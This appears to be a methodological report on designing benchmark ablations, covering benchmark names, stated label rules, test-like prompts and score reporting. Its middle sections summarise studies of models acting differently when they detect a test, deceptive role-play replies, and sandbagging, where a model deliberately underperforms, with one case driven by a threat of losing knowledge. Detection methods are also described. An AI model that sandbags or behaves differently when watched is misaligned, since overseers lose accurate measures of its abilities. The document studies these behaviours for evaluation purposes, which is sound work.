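A tester can also state a rule that contradicts the benchmark's own and check whether naming the benchmark makes the model more likely to follow the benchmark's rule instead. For MultiNERD, the tester would instruct the model to label pronouns that refer to people. The instruction should make clear that this rule replaces any other, because a model told that a sentence comes from MultiNERD could otherwise reasonably follow MultiNERD's rules. The sentences should be new, so that the model can't have memorised their labels.

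In this invented example, 200 new sentences contain such a pronoun and 200 do not.

| Arm | Pronoun labelled as instructed (of 200) | Correct answers on sentences without a pronoun (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name | 188 | 164 |
| MultiNERD | 151 | 163 |

With the true name, the model reverts to MultiNERD's convention in 37 more sentences, while its other answers hardly change. This would be strong evidence that the name triggers a learned habit, since the habit has overridden an explicit instruction. If the two arms gave the same result, the tester would learn less, because the model might know MultiNERD's convention but be good at following instructions.

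No published experiment seems to have run this test with a benchmark's name. The closest is *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which changed the labels of nine datasets with two possible answers each. For film reviews, a model might have to answer "negative" when the review was positive. Across several reversed pairs, including "yes" and "no", GPT-4 scored 15.7 points lower than with the natural labels. When the researchers swapped the datasets' own label names, GPT-4 did about as well as guessing.

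A score near 50 percent doesn't mean that the model had lost the ability to judge the texts. Suppose it judges a share a of the items correctly and follows the reversed rule on a share s. If s is the same for items it judges correctly and incorrectly, its accuracy is

s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a)

When s is one half, this equals 50 percent for any value of a. GPT-4 may therefore have followed the new rule about half the time and the old one otherwise. The split probably varied by task, since the strongest models could reverse the labels well on some tasks, such as judging sentiment. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4 above chance but left a large gap.

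Models can be even less likely to follow reversed labels when they have to infer the reversal from examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that models trained to follow instructions scored far below chance on this task, which means they mostly kept to the ordinary labels. Extra training that made models treat labels as arbitrary symbols raised their scores to chance or slightly above.

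In 2025, leading models still could not reliably set learned habits aside. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on instructions that go against their usual training, such as giving varied advice without lists or paragraph breaks. On the English questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 and GPT-5 scored 73.7, both at high reasoning effort. Reasoning seems to help, as the reasoning version of a large Qwen3 model scored 54.2 and the ordinary version scored 40.3. Some of these instructions may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to habit, and none concerned a benchmark's label conventions. The results make it plausible that a benchmark's name could lead a model to depart from a stated rule, but they don't show how often this happens.

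### Whether knowing the rules is inflation

People disagree about whether the points a model gains from knowing a benchmark's label conventions count as inflation. The model would also gain those points on new questions written to the same rules, but not on questions written to different ones, so the answer depends on which questions the score is meant to predict.

One side argues that a model scores too low when it isn't given the rules. The people who wrote the gold labels had guidelines, and new annotators often practise on labelled documents first. A model that has to guess the conventions has a harder task than they did. GPT-5's score of 46 on NCBI Disease could lead a hospital to reject it, even though it scored 73 when given the instructions a human annotator would get. Wang and Heckel similarly found that practice with a medical diagnosis test raised the score of MedGemma, a small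 medical model from Google, from 69.4 to 86 percent.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare such preparation to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban the practice, and people came to see it as an excellent way to train. On this view, preparation is legitimate as long as it is available to every competitor.

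The opposing argument is that users won't supply the benchmark's name, just as they wouldn't type one of Molmo's style tags. Many users wouldn't want the benchmark's conventions either. MultiNERD's "media" label covers languages as well as films and books. GoLLIE's score on that label rose from 13.6 to 69.1 with the guidelines, but someone who asks which media a text mentions probably doesn't want "French" in the answer. Learned conventions can even cause errors when a user has different ones, as they did when GoLLIE labelled political parties.

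Both views are reasonable, but they suit different uses of a score:

| Purpose of the score | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Predicting how well a model will serve people who ask in their own words | No name or special rules, and a grader that accepts any sensible form of the right answer |
| Choosing a model to label data by written guidelines | Rules stated, name left out |
| Comparing the ability behind several models' scores | The same rules, or the same training, for every model |
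| Choosing a model to fine-tune for a particular task | The same training for every model |

Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend testing a model directly to judge whether it is ready for immediate use, and testing it after shared training to judge what it could achieve once someone has adapted it.

The argument about human annotators supports stating the rules, but not leaving the benchmark's name in the prompt. The annotators worked from guidelines rather than from memory of the answers, and the name helps only models that have learned something about the benchmark. The argument about users doesn't justify a strict grader that marks "1,200" wrong when the prompt doesn't mention commas.

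## Separating the name from the news that it is a test

A benchmark's name also reveals that a question is part of a test, which could change a model's score even if the model knows nothing about the benchmark. The model might work for longer, add caveats that confuse the grader, or answer badly on purpose. Recognising a test can also mask part of the benefit of knowing the benchmark. If knowing the benchmark raises the score by four points and recognising a test lowers it by three, a name ablation will show that including the name raises the score by only one point.

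### Accuracy with test-like wording

Most studies of how models react to being tested measure refusals or honesty. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy, using one small open model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They wrote test-like and ordinary versions of the prompts for six scenarios. The test-like version usually had headings like those of a marking scheme and asked the model to show its work, while the ordinary version asked only for the answer. They ran both versions at medium and high reasoning effort.

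| Scenario | Runs per version and setting | Accuracy at medium effort, ordinary → test-like | Accuracy at high effort, ordinary → test-like | Extra characters of reasoning, medium / high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 50 | Up 2 points | Up 12 points | 363 / 296 |
| Repairing code | 19 | 37% → 37% | 37% → 42% | Not reported |
| Giving citations | 20 | 100% → 35% | 100% → 25% | 136 / 3 |
| Praise for confidence → praise for caution | 24 | 63% → 63% | 67% → 79% | 547 / 546 |
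| "Your reasoning will be reviewed" | 24 | 67% → 63% | 67% → 75% | 1,296 / 1,111 |
| Test-like headings in Urdu | 24 | 75% → 83% | 79% → 67% | 493 / 145 |

Two of the rows can't show the effect of presenting a prompt as a test. The test-like citation prompt required exactly three article identifiers, while the ordinary one let the model admit uncertainty and give none, which it did about three quarters of the time. The fourth scenario compared two kinds of praise, so it had no test-like version to compare with an ordinary one.

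In the other four, accuracy changed little and not always in the same direction. The differences in the scenarios with 24 runs were one to three answers. The largest arithmetic gain was six answers out of 50, which would be statistically significant only if no answer had changed from right to wrong. Across the arithmetic tasks, increases in reasoning length were only weakly correlated with increases in accuracy, at about 0.07 for medium effort and 0.27 for high effort.

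The test-like prompts asked the model to show its work, so the extra length may only mean that the model was following instructions. Measuring the effect of announcing a test would require both versions to give the same instructions about showing work and formatting answers.

The arithmetic results show how test-like wording could change a score by changing the format of replies. The share of replies that contained only a number fell by 42 percentage points at medium effort and 40 at high effort. Ahmed and colleagues graded the last whole number in each reply, so the extra text did not lower the score. If the grader had accepted only a bare number, the small gain could have been a large loss.

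Newer models also score differently when a task looks less like a benchmark item, but the reason may be unrelated to testing. *RealSWE* (2026) reworded programming tasks as requests that a user might realistically type. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 53.9 to 45.9 percent. The rewording also removed information, which could explain the whole drop. Scores fell more on bug fixes (9.1 points on average), where a precise description of the right behaviour may matter most, than on requests for new features (3.7 points).

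### Why the comparison needs a neutral version

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, designed a cleaner comparison by putting each of three openings before the same request. The openings differed only in one clause, which described the request as "part of an internal safety evaluation", as sent by a user in a live interaction, or as "a standalone request". They used 20 requests, some harmful and some harmless, and worded each in two ways. They collected seven replies to every version, or 840 per model. A second language model judged which replies were refusals, without seeing the opening.

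The table shows differences in the refusal rate, in percentage points. The last column is the sum of the other two.

| Model | Test minus live use | Live use minus neutral | Test minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Instruct 7B | +4.3 | +7.5 | +11.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | −15.0 | +11.4 | −3.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −8.9 | +5.7 | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −19.6 | +24.6 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −7.1 | +3.9 | −3.2 |

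Mistral and the smaller Llama refused less with the test opening than with the live-user opening, mostly because mentioning a live user made them refuse more. Without the neutral opening, the gap would have looked like a large effect of announcing a test. Only OLMo reacted strongly to the test announcement itself, and it acquired that reaction in the later training that turned it into an assistant. Before that training, it refused 25.7 percent of the time with both the test and neutral openings.

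Nayan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests. The models complied 18.0 percent of the time with the original prompts, 12.2 percent when told that the situation was real, and 13.2 percent when told that a grader would assess the response. Both statements lowered compliance, but comparing only those two conditions would suggest that the wording hardly mattered.

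The differences between model families are uncertain. When Burnat and Davidson used another judge, which looked for unsafe content instead of asking whether the reply had helped with the harmful task, only Llama 3.1 8B still differed significantly from OLMo. They have planned, but not yet run, a control for familiarity with the benchmark. They would first score each item for how familiar it seems to the model, then check whether the effect of the opening persists on the least familiar items. If the effect disappeared there, it would probably depend on recognising the items.

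More importantly, the experiment measured refusals rather than accuracy. A refusal scores zero on a benchmark, but models rarely refuse ordinary questions. GPT-OSS-20B refused almost none of the arithmetic tasks in either version. A 12-point change in refusals, measured on mostly sensitive requests, is therefore weak evidence of how a mathematics score would change.

The phrase "safety evaluation" may also affect a model differently from "benchmark". *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied Qwen3-32B's responses to 55 harmful requests. The model's reasoning sometimes mentioned a test unprompted. It complied 57.3 percent of the time when it took the request as a test of its abilities and 25.2 percent when it took it as a test of its safety. This is a correlation, and the paper's account of a follow-up experiment on cause contradicts itself about the direction of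 the effect. Still, a tester who wants to isolate the effect of the name "GSM8K" should announce a test of ability and leave out the word "safety".

### Making a test look like ordinary use

A tester can also try to hide that a prompt is a test, as Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) did with 371 role-playing items in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*. They used a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations) to score how much each prompt resembled ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rewrote each prompt seven times, and they kept the best-scoring rewrite, or the original if no rewrite scored better.

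Across six models, deceptive replies fell by about 25 percentage points on average, while honest replies and refusals each rose by about 13 points. Claude Opus 4.1 gave 141 honest replies, up from 24. GPT-OSS-20B, the model in Ahmed and colleagues' study, showed no significant change.

However, the rewriting often changed the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and a manager asks what happened. In the rewritten version, a user describes the same problem and asks what to tell the manager. Claude made up an excuse in the first case and advised honesty in the second. Playing a dishonest character and advising a real person are different tasks, so the change in behaviour may have nothing to do with testing.

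The probe scores support this doubt. After rewriting, only 26.4 percent of the prompts passed the threshold for ordinary use, up from 14.8 percent, so the probe still classed most of them as tests even though behaviour had changed a great deal. Xiong and colleagues also tried random rewrites, which left the probe scores almost unchanged, but they did not report how those rewrites affected the models' replies, and they did not measure accuracy.

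Telling a model that it isn't being tested may not work either. In an experiment in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), the system prompt stated that the conversation was ordinary use and "not a test or benchmark". When asked whether the exchange was real or an evaluation, six models still chose "evaluation" for between 12 and 78 percent of the prompts. The reasoning version of each model chose "evaluation" more often than the ordinary one. A tester who includes such a statement should therefore ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether it believes the statement.

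### How much depends on the exact wording

A prompt can announce a test in many ways, and a result from one wording may not hold for others. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) demonstrates this most clearly. Researchers often build a probe from the difference between a model's average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use. They then measure how well the probe separates new examples, and some have asked whether it does so better in larger models.

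Noël wrote six test openings and six ordinary-use openings and combined them into 36 pairs, always with identical task text. For four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair. When the test opening described monitoring by an oversight team, the correlation was +0.94 if the ordinary-use opening described an agent partway through a job and −0.82 if it described a private chat. When the test opening announced a benchmark, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.67.

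These correlations were fairly stable, although correlations over four models can easily be noise. When Noël split the scoring examples in half, the trends from the two halves agreed closely, with an estimated reliability of 0.87 for the full set. Trends in both directions also appeared in two other model families. In the main experiment, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variation in the scores.

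These are measurements of activations, so the numbers don't carry over to benchmark accuracy. The lesson about design does. If the effect of a test announcement varies from one wording to another, adding items will not average that variation away. The standard error of the estimated effect is roughly

√(w² / k + s²)

where k is the number of wordings, w is how much the true effect varies between them (as a standard deviation), and s is the error from having a limited number of items. Suppose that w is 3 points and that 1,000 items give an s of 1 point. With one wording, the standard error is 3.2 points. Using 10,000 items reduces it only to 3.0, while using nine wordings with the original 1,000 items reduces it to 1.4 or less.

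Answers can also be very sensitive to wording. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks and found an average gap of 74.7 points between the highest and lowest accuracy across valid phrasings of the same problems. This gap grows as more phrasings are tried, so it overstates the difference between two typical phrasings. It is still a good reason to measure how much harmless rewordings affect the score before attributing a change to telling the model that it is being tested.

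### When a test lowers the score

A model that knows it is being tested may also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Ablations for “Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming”* describes an early case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperformed when it had reason to think that a high score would lead developers to remove some of its knowledge, but not when the only consequence was that the developers would be very sad. So the threat of losing abilities, and not just the test, seems to have mattered.

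More recent experiments also give the model a motive to underperform. *Propensities Please* (2026) used a system prompt that told the model it would be modified if it scored high on a test of dangerous capabilities, and that it should therefore secretly underperform. Results from such prompts show that a model can underperform under pressure, but they don't measure how often this happens on an ordinary benchmark. The name of a benchmark for dangerous knowledge might imply a similar threat, though the name "GSM8K" does not.

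Sandbagging is hard to detect because a tester usually doesn't know how well the model could have done. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform on certain tests and another team tried to identify them. Even when the second team could train the models further, it misclassified three out of five.

A score far below chance would be strong evidence that a model is underperforming on purpose. On 200 questions with four options, guessing gets about 50 right, so a model that gets only 30 right probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama 3 8B answered E or F 58 percent of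 the time. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, this habit produces a score near chance, as if the model didn't know the answers.

If announcing a test lowers a score, the tester should look for simpler causes before suspecting sandbagging. The grader may have failed to parse longer replies, or the model may have refused more often. If neither explains the drop, the tester can shuffle the answer options and check whether the model keeps choosing the same letters. An even spread of letters doesn't rule out sandbagging, because a larger model may underperform in a less obvious way.

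### The arm to add

The name ablation needs one more arm, in which the prompt includes "This is a benchmark question" but no benchmark name. The prompts with an invented name and the true name should use the same wording apart from the name, so that it is equally clear in all three arms that the question is from a test.

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 GSM8K questions with each of these openings:

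| Opening | Score | Average length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a question in English." | 71.0% | 900 characters |
| "This is a benchmark question." | 69.0% | 1,300 characters |
| "This is a benchmark question from Corvane." | 69.3% | 1,310 characters |
| "This is a benchmark question from GSM8K." | 73.2% | 1,290 characters |

The score rises by 2.2 points from the first row to the last. The middle rows divide this into a loss of 2.0 points from telling the model it is being tested, a gain of 0.3 from including any name, and a gain of 3.9 from using the name GSM8K. Comparing only the first and last rows would have missed almost half of the true name's effect. If about 10 percent of the results change in each comparison, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the gain from the true name is clear but the loss from mentioning a test is not. The reasoning grew longer when the prompt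 mentioned a benchmark and stayed at that length when the prompt named GSM8K, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the 3.9-point gain.

Like the name, the announcement will seem to have no effect if the questions already reveal that this is a test. A tester can name the benchmark without announcing a test, as in "A user copied this question from GSM8K and needs the answer", and run the same sentence with "Corvane". If the real name again adds about 4 points over the invented one, its effect doesn't depend on the announcement. If the gain disappears, the model may use what it knows about GSM8K only when it expects to be graded.

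Noël's results illustrate why each of these openings should come in several wordings. The tester can reword "This is a benchmark question" as "The next item comes from a test set" or "Your answer will count towards a benchmark score", and add the names in the same way. The last wording also mentions a consequence, so the tester should report its result separately as well as in the average.

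## Combining the results and reporting the score

A name ablation on published items can't show whether the name helped the model recall the benchmark's rules or its answers. The model has no remembered answers to fresh items, and it doesn't need to recall the rules if the prompt states them. Running the ablation on both published and fresh items, with and without the rules stated, gives eight scores that can separate these explanations.

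### A combined audit

The figures in this example are invented. A model answers 1,000 published items and 1,000 fresh ones with four versions of the prompt. The versions without the benchmark's real name use an invented one, so every prompt names a benchmark equally clearly. The scores are percentages.

| Items | No real name | Real name | Rules stated, no real name | Rules stated, real name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
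| Published | 78.0 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.2 |
| Fresh | 74.0 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 77.6 |

Without the rules, naming the benchmark adds 5.0 points on published items and 3.4 on fresh ones. The model can't have memorised the fresh items, so recall doesn't explain the 3.4 points, which are most of the 5.0-point gain on published items.

On fresh items, naming the benchmark raises the score by 3.4 points when the prompt leaves out the rules, but by only 0.1 points when the prompt states them. Stating the rules without the name raises the score by 3.5 points. Nearly all of the name's effect therefore came from label conventions that the tester could have written into the prompt.

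On published items, naming the benchmark still adds 1.7 points when the prompt states the rules. This gain is more likely to come from item recall, with the name helping the model find answers it has memorised, than from a rule missing from the prompt. If a rule were missing, the name should have raised the score on fresh items too, and it did not.

The model also scores 4.0 points higher on published items than on fresh ones (81.5 and 77.5) when the prompt states the rules but leaves out the name. The model may recall some published answers without the name, or recognise the published questions from their wording and work harder on them. The published questions may also be easier.

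The rules raised both scores by 3.5 points. If the model had already been recognising many published questions and following their conventions, the rules should have helped less on those questions. The equal gain counts against that form of unaided recognition, but not against recognition that only makes the model work for longer.

### Finding the cause of the remaining gap

To check whether the published items are easier, the tester can run both sets on reference models that can't have been trained on the published items, for instance because their training data ended before the benchmark came out. The prompts state the rules and leave out the benchmark's name. If the reference models also score about 4 points higher on the published items, difficulty is enough to explain the gap. If they score the same on both sets, the tested model's advantage probably comes from recall or recognition.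 If they score 2.5 points higher on the published items, difficulty leaves about 1.5 points of the tested model's gap unexplained.

The subtraction assumes that a difference in difficulty affects every model equally, so the reference models should score close to the tested model. Such models may not exist for an old benchmark, because models that predate it are often much weaker. Human scores are then the better comparison. People who have seen neither set answer a mix of items from both, and a gap between their scores on the two sets is evidence of a difference in difficulty. Each item needs answers from several people, because the gap would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points with only one answer per item.

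If difficulty doesn't explain the gap, twins (copies of items with a detail changed so that the answer is different) can show whether the model is recalling the old answers.

The audit also breaks down the score of 83.0 that a developer would report from published items with the name in the prompt:

83.0 = 74.0 + 3.4 + 1.6 + 4.0

The model scores 74.0 on fresh items when the prompt includes neither the name nor the rules. Adding the name raises the score by 3.4 points on fresh items and by a further 1.6 on published ones. Apart from this effect, scores are 4.0 points higher on published items than on fresh ones. People dispute whether the 3.4 points, which come from conventions, are inflation. Without them, the estimated inflation is 1.6 points if the published items are easier by the full 4.0 points, and 5.6 if they are no easier.

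### How certain these results are

The table gives 95 percent intervals for the main results, assuming that 10 percent of answers change between right and wrong in each prompt comparison.

| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Name gain, published items, no rules | 5.0 | 3.1 to 6.9 |
| Name gain, fresh items, no rules | 3.4 | 1.5 to 5.3 |
| Difference between those two gains | 1.6 | −1.1 to 4.3 |
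| Name gain, published items, rules stated | 1.7 | −0.3 to 3.7 |
| Name gain, fresh items, rules stated | 0.1 | −1.9 to 2.1 |
| Published minus fresh, rules stated, no name | 4.0 | 0.5 to 7.5 |

Naming the benchmark clearly helps on both sets, but the evidence that the name aids recall is weak. The two gains differ by 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. Each gain has a standard error of about 1 point, and the difference combines both errors, so its standard error is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points.

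To detect such a difference with 80 percent power, the tester would need this many items in each set:

n = 2 × d × (2.8 / difference)² = 2 × 0.10 × (2.8 / 0.016)² ≈ 6,100

Here d is the share of answers that change. The number of items needed is probably higher, because benchmark questions tend to resemble one another. Llewellyn and colleagues measured this clustering with the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered items and approaches 1 for strongly clustered ones. It was 0.71 for GSM8K and 0.90 for MMLU's world history questions. If clustering reduced the number of independent items as much as it did in their tests of resistance to attacks, the tester would need between 8,000 and 34,000 items.

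Few testers can write 6,000 fresh questions. It may take less work to look for recall by counting how often the model answers a twin with the original question's answer. Without such evidence, testers should report that the audit suggests some recall but doesn't establish it.

### What each pattern of results shows

In this table, a gain or gap means one that is too large for chance to explain easily.

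| Pattern of results | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| The name helps on both sets, and stating the rules removes the gain | The name supplied label conventions |
| The name helps only on published items, even with the rules stated | The name probably helped the model recall items |
| The name helps on both sets, even with the rules stated | The cause is something other than recall or the stated rules, such as longer working, a missing rule or better rule-following |
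| The name helps under strict grading but not under lenient grading | The name changed the form of the answers |
| Mentioning a benchmark changes the score, and the real name adds nothing | The model reacts to being tested; it may still know this benchmark |
| A wrong name produces the errors that the other benchmark's rules predict | Names can trigger learned conventions, but the amount of inflation is unknown |
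| Published items score higher, and similar reference models show the same gap | The published items are easier |
| Published items score higher, and similar reference models show no gap | Recall or unaided recognition probably raised the published score |
| A contamination test is positive, but the published and fresh scores match | The model has probably seen the benchmark, with no measured effect on the score |
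| Published items score higher, and there are no reference models or human scores | None about inflation |
| The name makes no difference, and the model identifies the benchmark without it | None about recognition; the tester should repeat the ablation on disguised items |
| The name makes no difference, but the interval includes effects of several points | None; the test needs more items |

A match between published and fresh scores doesn't rule out learned conventions, which would raise both. Recall can also go unnoticed if the fresh items are easier.

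### What evaluation software puts in the prompt

A reader needs to know what was in the prompt to place a published score in this scheme. Many testers use the default prompts of public software. The defaults below mostly leave out the benchmark's name but sometimes include other cues.

LM Evaluation Harness is a widely used program from the research group EleutherAI. A copy of its MMLU task files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contains MMLU's usual header, with a different subject in each file. The question template contains only the question, four options and "Answer:".

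The files also contain dataset names, such as `hails/mmlu_no_train`, but these don't go into the prompt. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Configuration Reference*, the fields `dataset_path` and `dataset_name` specify which data to load, while the text in `description` goes in front of the worked examples. Finding "mmlu" in a task file is therefore not evidence that the prompt included it. LM Evaluation Harness' tutorial, *Your First Task*, describes the `--write_out` option for inspecting the finished prompts.

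A reader who knows only that a score came from LM Evaluation Harness can't tell what the prompt contained, because users can change it. The harness's *Prompt Formats* describes ready-made layouts that a user can select for a run, and the standard multiple-choice layout has no opening instruction unless the user writes one. A user can also add a system prompt, as the harness's *Chat Templates* explains, and could name the benchmark there.

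Other programs have different defaults. Inspect Evals' *MMLU* documents two prompts in a public collection of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's software. The prompt without worked examples leaves out the subject, while the one with five examples includes it. EvalScope, another evaluation program, leaves the subject out of its MMLU prompt, and its *LLM Benchmarks* shows a prompt for AIME 2025 that doesn't mention the contest. However, a Hugging Face collection includes a template that names its test, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The template follows the style of Google's T5 and begins "boolq question:".

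| Default prompt | Subject included? | Benchmark named? |
|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness, MMLU task files | Yes | No |
| LM Evaluation Harness, standard multiple-choice layout | No | No |
| Inspect Evals, MMLU without examples | No | No |
| Inspect Evals, MMLU with five examples | Yes | No |
| EvalScope, MMLU | No | No |
| EvalScope, AIME 2025 | Yes | No |
| T5-style template, BoolQ | No | Yes |

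Naming the subject may matter little, since Alzahrani and colleagues found changes of at most 0.6 points when they deleted it. Other differences between programs can matter far more. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three MMLU programs in 2023. LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 and 63.6 percent with the two that included the subject header and 48.8 percent with the one that didn't. But the third program also compared the probabilities of whole answers instead of looking only at the letter, so the 15-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the header.

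Grading can hide nearly all of a model's ability. On 200 MMLU questions, Inspect Evals reports 84 percent for GPT-5.1 and zero for Gemini 3 Pro, whose run timed out after more than 100 questions. Gemini's replies included reasoning instead of only the answer letter in the required format, so the grader marked them wrong. Stating the format in the prompt did not prevent this, so a tester also needs to check that the model follows it.

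### What developers disclose

In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) complained that many developers gave too little information for outsiders to recreate their prompts. They retested 25 models with simple, mostly identical prompts and published every prompt and reply. Their scores differed from the developers' by up to 5.0 points, which is as much as naming the test added in the invented audit.

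All eight closed-weight models scored lower than reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Thirteen of the 17 open-weight models scored slightly higher. Undisclosed prompts could explain part of this pattern, but some developers had also tested private versions of their models. The comparison can't show whether any of the original prompts named MMLU.

Disclosure was still uneven in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' reports from that spring against a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The reports gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of them. *EvalCards* (2025) searched technical reports, model cards, blogs and code repositories for information about how OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Gemini Flash 2.0 were tested. Its summary tables record whether a test was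 zero-shot, meaning without worked examples, but this doesn't show whether the prompt named the benchmark.

Some developers acknowledge problems with their own checks or scores in reports from 2026, such as those on K2-Horizon and Claude Opus 4.6, but these examples don't show how often developers now publish full prompts.

Recent reporting standards cover much of what a reader needs. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a standard for software engineering tests, requires the exact prompts, the versions of the model and benchmark, the date and time of the run, and confidence intervals. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers which choices of prompt and scoring make a comparison between models fair. A reader can check the exact prompt for the benchmark's name, but needs an ablation to tell how much the name changed the score.

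### What a report should publish

A report on a benchmark score should include:

- the full text of every prompt as the model received it, including system prompts, worked examples and tool results;
- every arm the tester ran, including those that showed nothing;
- the difference between arms on the same items, with an interval and the number of answers that changed in each direction;
- the score on fresh items with the rules stated and the benchmark unnamed.

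Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, show how a prompt can state a benchmark's rule without naming the benchmark. For QuAC, a test of conversational question answering, their prompt tells the model to "reply exactly CANNOTANSWER" when the passage has no answer, which is the special reply QuAC expects. They also publish a grading rule that is not in the prompt: a question counts as unanswerable if at least half of the reference answers mark it as such. They report the spread over three runs, but a report also needs an interval that accounts for the limited number of questions.

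The counts in each direction matter because the same net gain can be strong or weak evidence. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, compared smaller and larger versions of models that answer questions about images, and published both counts for each case in which the smaller model did better. In two of these cases, the smaller model led by five questions. The counts were 5 to 0 in one case, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03 by the exact McNemar test, and 54 to 49 in the other, which gives about 0.35.

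Their study also shows why a report should list every comparison. Of 375 cases in which the smaller model led by at least five questions, 133 had p-values below 0.05. Only 16 remained significant after the researchers corrected for all 10,434 comparisons from which they had selected these cases. A tester who tries the benchmark's name in many templates and reports only the largest gain is making the same kind of selection.

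A sample report in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the standard that the 2025 review used, shows how to report an unusually good result. It gives a model's average score, 47.3 percent, and its best, 68.8 percent, and explains that the best run used a prompt with a more "academic" framing. A reader who saw only the best score would not know that it depended on the prompt.

Publishing the model's replies lets others check the grading. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a study of small language models, found that a single choice in the evaluation procedure could change accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. The study kept all the replies so that others could rescore them with a different grader. If a benchmark's items must stay secret, the developer can still publish the template, the grader and the results for each item under anonymous numbers.

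For the invented audit, the main result would be 77.5 percent (interval 74.9 to 80.1) on fresh items, with the rules stated and the benchmark unnamed. The report would also give the 83.0 percent on published items and explain that naming the benchmark added 5.0 points there, mostly by supplying label conventions. The cause of the 4.0-point gap between published and fresh items would remain unestablished until reference models or people had answered both sets.
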